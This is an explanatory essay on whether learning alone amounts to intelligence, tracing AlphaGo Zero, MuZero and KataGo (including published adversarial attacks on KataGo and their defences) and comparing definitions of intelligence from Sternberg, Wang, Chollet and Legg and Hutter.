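# Whether AI systems can adapt to and shape their environment, and whether learning alone counts as intelligence

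## The argument and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the 1950s about what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, including whether learning is enough. Most modern AI systems acquire their skills from data or practice, and in some fields they have overtaken the best human specialists. Some critics answer that a machine could learn superbly and still lack intelligence, because an intelligent being also copes when its surroundings change and alters them to suit itself.

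The critics' usual example is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind described in October 2017. It plays Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a nineteen-by-nineteen board. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that the program studied no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing against itself. According to its developers, whose figures appear in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), it needed three days and 4.9 million games to match the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It later beat that version 100 games to zero. But AlphaGo Zero could not switch to chess on its own or add a row to the board. People had chosen the game, the board and what counted as winning before training began. A successor, AlphaZero, did learn chess, but only after DeepMind's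 researchers had supplied the rules.

### Agents, training and deployment

The argument's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Melanie Mitchell's chapter *Rewards for Robots* explains the basic terms with the example of Rosie, a robot dog that has to walk up to a ball and kick it.

Rosie is the agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Her environment is everything outside her that she can observe and affect, here the field and the ball. Her only observation is an estimate of how many steps she is from the ball, and she can step forward, step backward, or kick. When a kick connects, the program adds 10 to a running total. That number is the reward. It matters only because people wrote an algorithm that uses it to change Rosie's later choices, and she has no desire for it.

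The algorithm keeps a table with a value for every combination of distance and action. All the values start at zero, so at first Rosie acts at random. In Mitchell's illustration, she kicks the ball successfully by chance on the 351st attempt, and the value of kicking at distance zero rises to 10. In the next round, she happens to step forward from distance one and reaches the ball. The value of that step rises to 8, slightly less than 10 because the reward is still one move away. Over further rounds, actions at greater distances from the ball gain useful values too. Mitchell ran the process as a simulation in which Rosie started up to twenty-five steps away, and after about three hundred rounds Rosie performed the task perfectly from any starting point. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on an observation. Rosie's policy is to pick the action with the highest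 value at her current distance.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, state the general problem in one line. The agent should find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s is the state of the world at each step, a is the action that the policy π picks in that state, and r is the reward. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less (it was 0.8 for Rosie), and E is the average over chance events. M gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Mitchell supplied Rosie's M, r and list of actions, and learning changed only π. This is learning in a fixed setting, where people set the environment's rules, the goal and the possible actions, and none of these changes while the system learns.

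A table is enough for twenty-six distances, but a car in a crowded city faces an effectively infinite number of situations. Engineers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights during training, and engineers usually freeze them before deployment, the period when the system is in use.

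The freeze matters when the world changes. Suppose that, after training, someone swaps Rosie's ball for one so large that she bumps into it while she still estimates that it is one step away. Her frozen table ranks "forward" highest at that distance, so she would keep pushing against the ball and never kick it. If the table kept updating, the value of stepping forward would fall with every failure until she tried a kick, which would work. That recovery would be adaptation, a change in behaviour that restores or improves performance in a new or altered environment, without redesign by people. Learning is broader and covers any improvement in performance that comes from experience and lasts beyond it. Shaping means changing the environment so that it serves the agent's goals better, as Rosie would if she dug a slope that rolled every ball back to her feet. She has no action that moves earth,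 so no amount of training would lead her to do this.

Writers define these terms differently. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis describe a thermostat as adapting to its sensor readings although it can learn no new action, so by their usage even a very simple device can adapt. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) separates two levels of adaptation. At the basic level, an agent keeps adjusting its actions to the state of a changing environment, as an autonomous vehicle does when it selects a route. At the further level, the agent also keeps learning, which limits the harm that changes do to its performance. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to treating learning as a search that ends once the agent has found a solution, and recommends treating it as adaptation that never finishes. Hamidi and Deacon take up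 that proposal in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) and look for its foundations in evolution and in theories of the origin of life. The critics who contrast "mere learning" with adaptation have in mind learning that stops, and the contrast is much smaller if learning never does.

### The argument in numbered premises

The argument has no canonical text. Reconstructed from several writers, it runs as follows.

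1. Intelligence requires adapting to an environment that changes, and shaping that environment.
2. AlphaGo Zero and self-driving cars learn only inside settings that other people fixed.
3. Other AI systems are like them in this respect.

Conclusion: learning alone is not intelligence, and these systems lack the rest of it.

The two claims in the conclusion need different amounts of support. To show that learning alone is not intelligence, a critic needs premise 1 and one example of a learner that neither adapts to its environment nor shapes it, such as AlphaGo Zero. To show that AI systems in general do neither, the critic also needs premise 3 and a usually unstated step from where a system learned to what it can do. A person who grew up in one town may manage well in another, and a program trained in a fixed setting might likewise cope outside it, but the only way to find out is to test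 it.

Premise 1 is partly a claim about what "intelligence" means, so experiments alone can't settle it. The definitions of intelligence that researchers use are also relevant, as are thought experiments about beings that have one of the abilities without the others. Deciding what counts as shaping the environment also requires some measure of influence, because every action changes the environment a little (Rosie moves the ball each time she kicks it), and the critics plainly mean more than that.

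Premise 2 joins two different cases. Go closely fits the description of a fixed setting. AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved during training because it was a copy of the program, but the rules, the goal and the legal moves did not change. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that such results had all come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world." How much people contributed beyond the rules is disputed. Marcus (2018) argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepMind had overstated its claim to have started from a blank slate.

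Self-driving cars fit premise 2 less well. People do write their goals, which takes care. In Quanta Magazine's example, the car must deliver its passenger promptly while obeying the law and giving human life its proper weight. But nobody can set in advance the weather, what cyclists do, or whether a bird flies straight at the camera. Experiments with altered versions of Go therefore test one half of premise 2, and the record of driverless cars in unfamiliar places and conditions tests the other.

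Every claim about AI in general rests on premise 3. Dupoux and two colleagues recently stated it bluntly, writing that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*." They describe learning in current AI as outsourced to people, because human experts have to collect new data and build another model when one fits its surroundings badly. Eight years earlier, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum similarly told Quanta that the creative exploration of ideas was going on mostly in the minds of the great AI researchers.

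Dupoux and colleagues object that deployed systems do not learn, whereas the critics of AlphaGo Zero object that it only learns. Despite the different wording, both describe a system that improves while people run its training and then stops changing.

Large language models, the text-trained networks behind current chatbots and AI agents, make premise 3 harder to assess than it was in 2017. They can improve using material in their current input while their weights stay unchanged, which researchers call in-context learning. Engineers also surround them with a harness, software that gives the model tools, notes and a loop in which to act. Whether a model with fixed weights adapts inside a harness is an empirical question, which researchers can test directly by putting agents into unfamiliar games or changing a task halfway through. Studies of continual learning, which means learning from a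 sequence of experiences without losing what came before, also provide direct evidence. The premise also concerns whether AI systems shape their environment, and the relevant evidence there is what they have already changed in the world.

### "Not yet", "not by this method", "never"

People who share these premises can still disagree about what machines might one day do, and the argument comes in at least three strengths.

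The mildest version of the argument is that AI systems cannot yet adapt as people do. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) discussed the original AlphaGo, a year before AlphaGo Zero appeared. They noted that skilled human players can adjust to a Go board of another size or shape, or to a rule that reverses the aim of the game. For many such variants, AlphaGo would need substantial reprogramming and retraining, directed by its developers. They took this as a sign that AlphaGo did not understand the game as humans do, which is a narrower claim than saying it lacked intelligence. They also said they believed Go systems could be built to do all of these things.

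Dupoux and colleagues hold the middle position, "not by this method". They think a larger training set will not solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases the data missed. They propose a different design, with one component that learns from observation, another that learns from action, and a controller that switches between them and takes over the choices engineers now make by hand. They present it as a research roadmap, which only makes sense if machines can have the missing ability.

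Nadin, who studies anticipation in living things at the University of Texas at Dallas, argues in *In folly ripe. In reason rotten* (2017) that AI systems will never adapt to and shape their environment. His essay contains nearly every piece of the argument. He writes that intelligence is an expression of adaptive behaviour, and that it involves learning but is not reducible to it. He says that the rules of Go already encode human knowledge and, on the subject of shaping, that AlphaGo Zero "did not invent a new game." He regards the creation of chess as humans shaping their own condition, and thinks AI's founders missed this when they set out to build machines that could win at it. He also notes that a navigation system can guide a driver or an autonomous vehicle to a known destination, but asks what happens when a storm has just washed away the bridge.

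The step from there to "never" depends on a theory of life. Nadin borrows the word "decidable" from mathematical logic, where it describes questions that a mechanical procedure can always answer, and extends it to anything that can be described fully and consistently. He argues that physical systems and computers are decidable in this sense but living things are not, because they act on possible futures and continually remake themselves. In his view, only living things can be intelligent, and a machine can at best mimic intelligence. He cites as a precursor the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that the machine "cannot find its own problems."

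Nadin's version of the argument is hard to test because he declines to set limits on what machines can accomplish. On his account, a program that adapted to every new game it was given would still be automating tasks that people associate with intelligence. He did offer one more specific thesis, that if neural networks could explain how proteins fold, then so could a hammer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the folded shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurement. That is a striking result for a method he had compared to a hammer, but his thesis was about explaining the folding process, which is different from predicting the final shape.

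Denning and Lewis come close to "never" for different reasons. They rank machines by what they can learn, from simple automation up to machines that think and understand, and conclude that nothing built so far is "the slightest bit intelligent", including those that win at chess and drive cars. They suggest that human intelligence may not be computable, because so much of it depends on the structure of the brain and on social life. They also admit that no scientific definition of intelligence exists, so their verdict on existing machines isn't based on an agreed standard.

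A single system that adapted well to changed conditions would refute the "not yet" version. If that system were a conventionally trained network with frozen weights, it would also be strong evidence against "not by this method". Neither result would do much to weaken Nadin's case, because it rests on the difference between living and non-living matter.

Many critics add a forecast that the missing abilities are far off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks based his on driverless cars. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora, expected such cars to join ordinary traffic slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years." Brooks agreed, and used the estimate to temper hopes for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The forecast needs its own evidence, because the three premises don't imply a date. Someone could accept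 all three and expect adaptive machines within a few years, or reject premise 1 and still think Urmson's estimate is about right.

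## What AlphaGo Zero learned and what was fixed for it

AlphaGo Zero is the critics' best example for premise 2, and its developers documented it well enough for readers to separate what it learned from what was built in. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes two components that improve each other. A neural network evaluates a single position, and a tree search looks ahead from that position by simulating moves.

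### How the program learned

The network takes as input the current board position, the seven previous positions and the colour to move. It outputs a probability for every possible move, p, and a number, v, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move. The weights are random before training, so neither output carries any information about Go.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move it records how often it has tried the move (its visits), the average value of the positions that followed (Q) and the network's initial probability for the move (P). At every step down the tree, it takes the move with the highest score on

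Q + c·P·√(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Total visits is the sum of the visits to all the moves available at that point, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried moves.

Suppose that c is 1 and there are two moves. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and 8 visits, while move B has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.4 and 1 visit. The square root of the 9 total visits is 3, so A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.70 and B scores 0.45 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.05. The search tries B, although A has the better average, because one visit gives little evidence of B's value. If this visit leads to a position worth −0.15, B's average drops to 0.15 and its score to about 0.57. A's score is now 0.71, so the search goes back to A.

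In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each move's share of the visits became its probability in a list, π. For the first thirty moves of a game, the program chose each move at random using the probabilities in π. After that, it always played the most visited move. π is usually a better guide than p because it includes the results of looking ahead.

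The training data came from self-play. AlphaGo Zero played both sides of each game and stored every position with its π and the final result z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An algorithm then adjusted the network's weights, θ, to reduce this measure of error, called the loss:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² grows as the predicted result moves away from the real one, and −π·log p is smallest when p matches π. The last term discourages very large weights (its c is a separate constant, set to 0.0001). Suppose the search in the example ended with 400 visits to A and 1,200 to B. Then π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, while p was 0.6 and 0.4. This makes −π·log p about 0.81, and it would fall to 0.56 if p matched π. Training therefore raises the network's probability for B, so the next search starts from a better guess. A new version of the network had to win more than 55%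 of 400 games against the current best before it took over the self-play.

The first full run of this loop, in 2017, took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, according to Silver and colleagues. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* incorrectly places this at the end of the run. AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, using 4 of Google's AI chips against the older version's 48. A larger network, trained for forty days, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

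The program rediscovered human players' standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variants that had been unknown. It mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. They gave it the exact rules, including the legal moves in every position and the way to score a finished game. They matched the network's input to a nineteen-by-nineteen grid. They also used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected to multiply the training data. The scoring rule also set the program's goal, since z, the game's outcome, records who won under that rule.

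The exact rules of Go gave the search a perfect simulator, so each move it tried led to the same position as it would on a real board. Silver and colleagues measured how much the search added by having the network trained for forty days play its most probable move without looking ahead. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning, the network alone rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. The network alone was slightly weaker than the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Most of the margin over human players therefore depended on an error-free simulator written by people.

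The overall design was also human work. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the idea of combining search with position evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. DeepMind's team took the network's structure from image recognition and tuned the search settings with a separate optimisation program. These contributions support Marcus's complaint about the "blank slate", although Silver and colleagues claimed only that the program began without knowledge of Go beyond its basic rules.

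AlphaGo Zero's weights did not change after training. During a match, its search still responded to each of the opponent's moves, which is adaptation at the basic level described in *What is an intelligent system?*. The search kept the part of its tree that still applied and discarded the rest. But nothing carried over from one game to the next, so AlphaGo Zero could have lost to the same plan repeatedly without getting better at countering it.

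### Changing the game

Lake and colleagues proposed their variants of Go for the original AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero's published design shows how it would fare on them. As built, it could not play on a larger board. Its network's move output has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, while a 21-by-21 board needs 442. Someone would have to rebuild the final layers and train them.

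Suppose someone edits the simulator so that the player with the lower score wins, but leaves the weights alone. The search would find the correct result wherever it reached the end of a game, but 1,600 simulations rarely get that far in the opening. Everywhere else it would depend on v, which would still be high for positions that won under the old rule, so the program would choose moves that lead to defeat. If training resumed, the same algorithm could probably learn the reversed game, since the only feedback it needs is who won.

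DeepMind showed in December 2017 that the algorithm could be reused in this way. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) to a superhuman level, in about a day of training according to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*. The method worked across a family of games, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* describes the need for people to specify the target as a clear remaining limit. Silver and Hassabis (2017) of DeepMind also qualified their hopes in *AlphaGo Zero*, suggesting that similar techniques could be applied to "other structured problems" such as protein folding.

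MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, removed the simulator from the search. It learned its own model of the game, made up of three functions. One turns the current observation into a list of numbers, another takes that list and a possible move and computes the next list along with any reward, and a third computes p and v from a list. The search runs entirely on these lists. Training requires them only to yield accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves, not to depict the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

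MuZero therefore answers one part of the fixed-setting claim by showing that a system can learn the consequences of its moves without people writing them down. The rest of the setting stayed fixed, with a program outside MuZero enforcing the rules, supplying the legal moves in the actual position, and reporting the winner. If the rules changed after training, the learned model would be wrong until it was trained further. But if training continued, MuZero could in principle correct the model without anyone rewriting the search, which is closer to adaptation than anything AlphaGo Zero could do.

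The most direct test of the changed-board cases comes from KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu developed and that volunteers have trained through self-play since 2020. A single KataGo network plays on many board sizes and under many rules, two kinds of change that AlphaGo Zero could not have handled. *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation* lists Japanese-style scoring and rules that count only stones among the options. The network receives the rules as part of its input, so it can change its play from one game to the next with its weights frozen.

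KataGo can handle varied boards and rules because its developers included them in its training. The network has already trained on smaller boards, so switching to one after a larger board presents nothing new to it. How well it plays on each size also depends on how much it trained on that size. Contributors spent several months training KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* on nine-by-nine games with three powerful graphics cards, and it became much stronger on that board than the main networks. In 2025 the project extended the software to boards of up to fifty lines, and contributors released a network suited to them. The reversed aim is not among KataGo's standard rules. Varied training widened the range of conditions the frozen network could handle, and people chose that range.

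### The attacks on KataGo

An opponent can also lead a program into unfamiliar positions without changing the rules. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary trained much as AlphaZero did, but it played against the victim instead of itself, and its search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough.

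The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It led KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the adversary lost all of the next thousand games.

Repeating the training against the protected version produced a different attack, called the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not use them. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses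 to human amateurs.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

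In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but with further training the adversary succeeded again using a slightly different version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. One alternated between training the adversary and training the victim for nine rounds, with each new victim practising against the latest adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

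| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest KataGo of 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo of December 2023, same defence | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023, same defence | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, defence extended | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
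| Victim after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Same adversary as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries and search budgets, so they are not a ranking of defences. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network already surpasses the best human players at 64 visits per move. By that estimate, even the 512-visit losses occurred at superhuman strength. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs, because a rule against repeating positions forbids it. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

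The defences did make attacking harder. The separately trained adversary in the table almost stopped winning once the nine-round victim searched more deeply. In that experiment, developing the attacks took eighteen times as much computing power as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But each defended system still lost to some new form of the same cyclic trick, and the differences between those forms hardly matter to a human player.

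These win rates apply to networks from May 2024 and earlier. KataGo has continued to train, and the project released a considerably stronger network in April 2026. The most prominent recent test was a match in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, who won 2–1. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Go Magic, 2026) explains that he received a two-stone handicap and extra time because people can no longer compete with the best programs on an even footing. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours plus thirty seconds a move, while KataGo had twenty seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns.

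Shin lost the first game badly. In the second he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points. He won the third by eleven and a half, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). 羊城晚报's account of the second game describes ordinary strategy and nothing like the cyclic trap. Three handicap games are weak evidence of relative strength, but they show a person changing his approach after a single defeat. KataGo does not update its weights during play, so it had no equivalent way to learn from its second-game loss before the third.

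### A gap in training or a failure to adapt

The original cyclic attack exposed a gap in training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused it, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on groups that form rings. Their transformer experiment supports this explanation by making the main alternative, the convolutional design, less likely. KataGo's quick recovery against the original adversary also fits, since the network could learn to handle those positions but had rarely encountered them before.

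The long series of losses is also a failure to adapt, in the sense used here. An opponent is part of the environment, so a new kind of opponent changes the environment, and KataGo's play did not improve over a thousand games against one. It could not have improved, because Wang and colleagues attacked a frozen copy. Their results therefore don't show what KataGo would have done if it had kept learning while it lost. Tseng and colleagues suggest such a defence, in which the victim updates alongside the adversaries trying to exploit it.

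The adversary shows that AlphaZero-style learning can recover when an opponent changes, if its training continues. It used much the same algorithm as KataGo. When the researchers blocked the passing trick, it found the cyclic attack, and when KataGo's developers trained KataGo against that attack, it found a variant. But people restarted its training and arranged its opponents, so it did not adapt entirely on its own.

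The nine-round experiment is the critics' strongest evidence, because it let KataGo learn from its defeats. Each new version quickly learned to beat the latest adversary, winning over 95% of games with 256 visits per move, and stayed strong against the earlier ones. It then lost to another ring with a different shape inside. A human novice can defend against the whole family after a short explanation. KataGo's weakness therefore lies partly in how narrowly it learns from examples, and a system with this weakness would adapt slowly even if its weights were never frozen.

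Premise 2 correctly describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. People supplied the rules, the board and the goal, which stayed the same throughout, as its developers' own list confirms. The premise is less secure when critics use it to describe what this kind of learning can do. AlphaZero applied the method to other games, MuZero learned without a supplied simulator, and KataGo handles changes to the board and scoring that AlphaGo Zero could not. In every case people still chose the range of games and ran the training, so none of these systems shows a program dealing with a truly new game by itself. We cannot tell from Go whether a learner could do that, because all these programs stopped learning before anyone changed the game.

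## Whether learning is enough for intelligence

Premise 1 holds that intelligence requires adapting to a changing environment and shaping it. Whether that is true depends partly on how intelligence is defined, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some mention only learning. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and the AI researcher Roger Schank said it means "getting better over time". Many others mention adapting to new situations. Only two, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Merriam-Webster dictionary, explicitly mention changing or manipulating the environment. The claim that intelligence requires shaping the environment therefore has much less support than the claim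 that it requires adapting.

### What four definitions require

Haier, Flynn and Sternberg (2016) each offer a definition in *Can we define Intelligence?*, and Sternberg's is the closest to premise 1. He says that intelligence combines analytical, creative, practical and wise thinking, and that people use it to learn from experience and to "adapt to, shape, and select environments." People usually try first to change themselves to fit their surroundings. If that fails, they often try to change the surroundings, and if that fails too, they may look for new ones. Someone who cannot concentrate in a noisy office might first try to get used to the noise, then ask for a partition, and finally look for another job.

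Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, argues that adapting to an environment is not enough for intelligence. Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, so as a species they are highly adaptive. But they have little ability to shape or select their environments, and Sternberg thinks this helps explain why people do not rank them among the more intelligent species. He also judges shaping by its results, and counts air pollution and human-caused climate change as failures of adaptive intelligence because they threaten human survival, however clever the technology behind them. A critic who uses his definition therefore can't treat every large effect on the environment as a sign of intelligence.

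AlphaGo Zero meets only the learning part of Sternberg's definition. It learned from experience during training, but it could not change the rules or the board, or switch to another game. The 2019 version of his theory, which ties intelligence to biological survival, hardly applies to a program.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (not the Wang who led the attacks on KataGo) defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources." The definition does not include shaping the environment. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that would solve its problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient when it would not have time to run one. Like a nurse on an emergency ward, such a system has limited speed and memory, faces new tasks that can arrive at any moment with some time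 pressure, and cannot reject a task just because its content is unfamiliar.

Adaptation in Wang's sense happens within the lifetime of a single system and depends on that system's past experience. A system that adjusts sensibly to what it has seen has adapted, even if the world then changes again and the adjustment makes matters worse. This is looser than the definition given earlier, which requires performance to recover or improve. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which he identifies with instinct in animals and computation in computers. He thinks a constant ability is usually simpler and more efficient in a fairly static environment, and that intelligence would not help in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence works better only where things change slowly enough for past experience to be some guide.

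After training, AlphaGo Zero has a constant ability in this sense. Its resources are limited, since it cannot search every continuation of a game, but Wang distinguishes limited resources from insufficient ones. A system can cope with limits by accepting only tasks it can already handle, and AlphaGo Zero accepts only Go positions.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites a survey of researchers and engineers in which Wang's definition was the most popular of nine, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. Chen nevertheless finds adaptation too broad a standard. Bacteria adapt, some viruses can infect several host species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet few people would call any of them intelligent. Some of these abilities come from evolution, which Wang excludes, so the objection applies more to adaptation in general than to his definition.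 Wang would find it harder to answer Chen's other objection, that a standard based on coping with present conditions undervalues planning for future ones.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, defines intelligence in the interview *François Chollet*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, as "the efficiency with which you acquire new skills". He means skills for tasks the learner did not prepare for, and he distinguishes intelligence from skill, which is what someone can already do. In his view, a person or machine shows intelligence by adapting to an environment that its creators did not anticipate. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents on this with a set of unfamiliar games.

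By Chollet's standard, AlphaGo Zero has superhuman skill but little intelligence. Its first full training run used 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Once its weights were frozen, it acquired no new skills. Comparing it with a person is somewhat unfair to the program, because it started with random weights, while a human beginner has years of experience with shapes, opponents and other games. Chen describes the learning-efficiency approach as comparing learners that start with equal knowledge, but a person and a program almost never do.

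The most mathematical of the four definitions comes from Legg and Hutter, who equate intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across "a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence. π is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward based on the same history. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent collects in that environment. No environment may give a total reward of more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

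K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can produce it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment's score, and it halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ sums the weighted scores over every environment that a computer program could produce and that respects the limit on reward.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 10 bits and a complex one of 20. The simple one has a weight of 1/1,024 and the complex one about 1/1,000,000. A specialist that scores 1.0 in the complex environment and 0.1 in the simple one gets a total of about 0.0001, almost all of it from the simple environment. A generalist that scores 0.5 in both gets about 0.0005, five times as much.

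Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight in their measure because they think intelligent reasoning favours simple explanations. People who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody would choose it without a special reason. Agents that look for simple patterns first do well on this measure.

Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which gets a very low Υ because it can only play chess. AlphaGo Zero would score badly for the same reason. They also describe a very basic learner that, like Rosie, relies on a table of past rewards. They argue that it would beat random behaviour in almost every environment, since nearly all of them have some pattern it can use. Because Υ measures breadth, a learner like that could well outrank a frozen program that plays Go better than any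 human.

K cannot be computed in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact Υ. The ranking of simple agents can also change with the programming language used to measure K. Wang also objects that Legg and Hutter ignore how much computation thinking requires. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises Υ, needs unlimited computing power, and Wang points out that most people would not regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

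Wang also objects that in this kind of model, actions can change the agent's rewards but not the environment. He is right about the environment's laws, because μ stays the same. But someone who dams a river changes the river without changing the laws of physics, and μ can represent that kind of change because its responses may depend on everything the agent has done. The formula therefore allows for shaping, and an agent scores higher when shaping its environment increases its reward.

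| Definition | Learning | Adaptation | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sternberg | Required | Required | Required |
| Wang | Required | Required | Absent |
| Chollet | Required, and it must be efficient | Implied | Absent |
| Legg and Hutter | Implied | Implied | Absent, but it can raise the score |

AlphaGo Zero does badly under all four definitions, three of which don't require a system to shape its environment, so the critics' verdict on it is fairly well supported. Wang and Chollet fault the way the program learns, Wang because it stopped learning and Chollet because it needed so many games. They agree with the critics about AlphaGo Zero, but their objections don't support the claim that intelligence requires something other than learning.

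### The case that learning is enough

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the most prominent defender of the opposite view. Early in 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that to him "learning is synonymous with intelligence". He was explaining that "general" in artificial general intelligence means the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain, so a training run on a single game would not qualify.

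Kantrowitz replied that current models then fall short, because they can look things up but the underlying model does not change. Hassabis largely agreed. He said he wanted models that keep learning in the world, with the model itself changing, but that nobody had yet worked out how to do this. He and the critics both think a system lacks something important if its learning ends with training, though he calls the missing part more learning and they call it adaptation.

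Four DeepMind researchers, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, had already turned this position into a hypothesis. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities associated with intelligence can be understood as serving one purpose, maximising reward.

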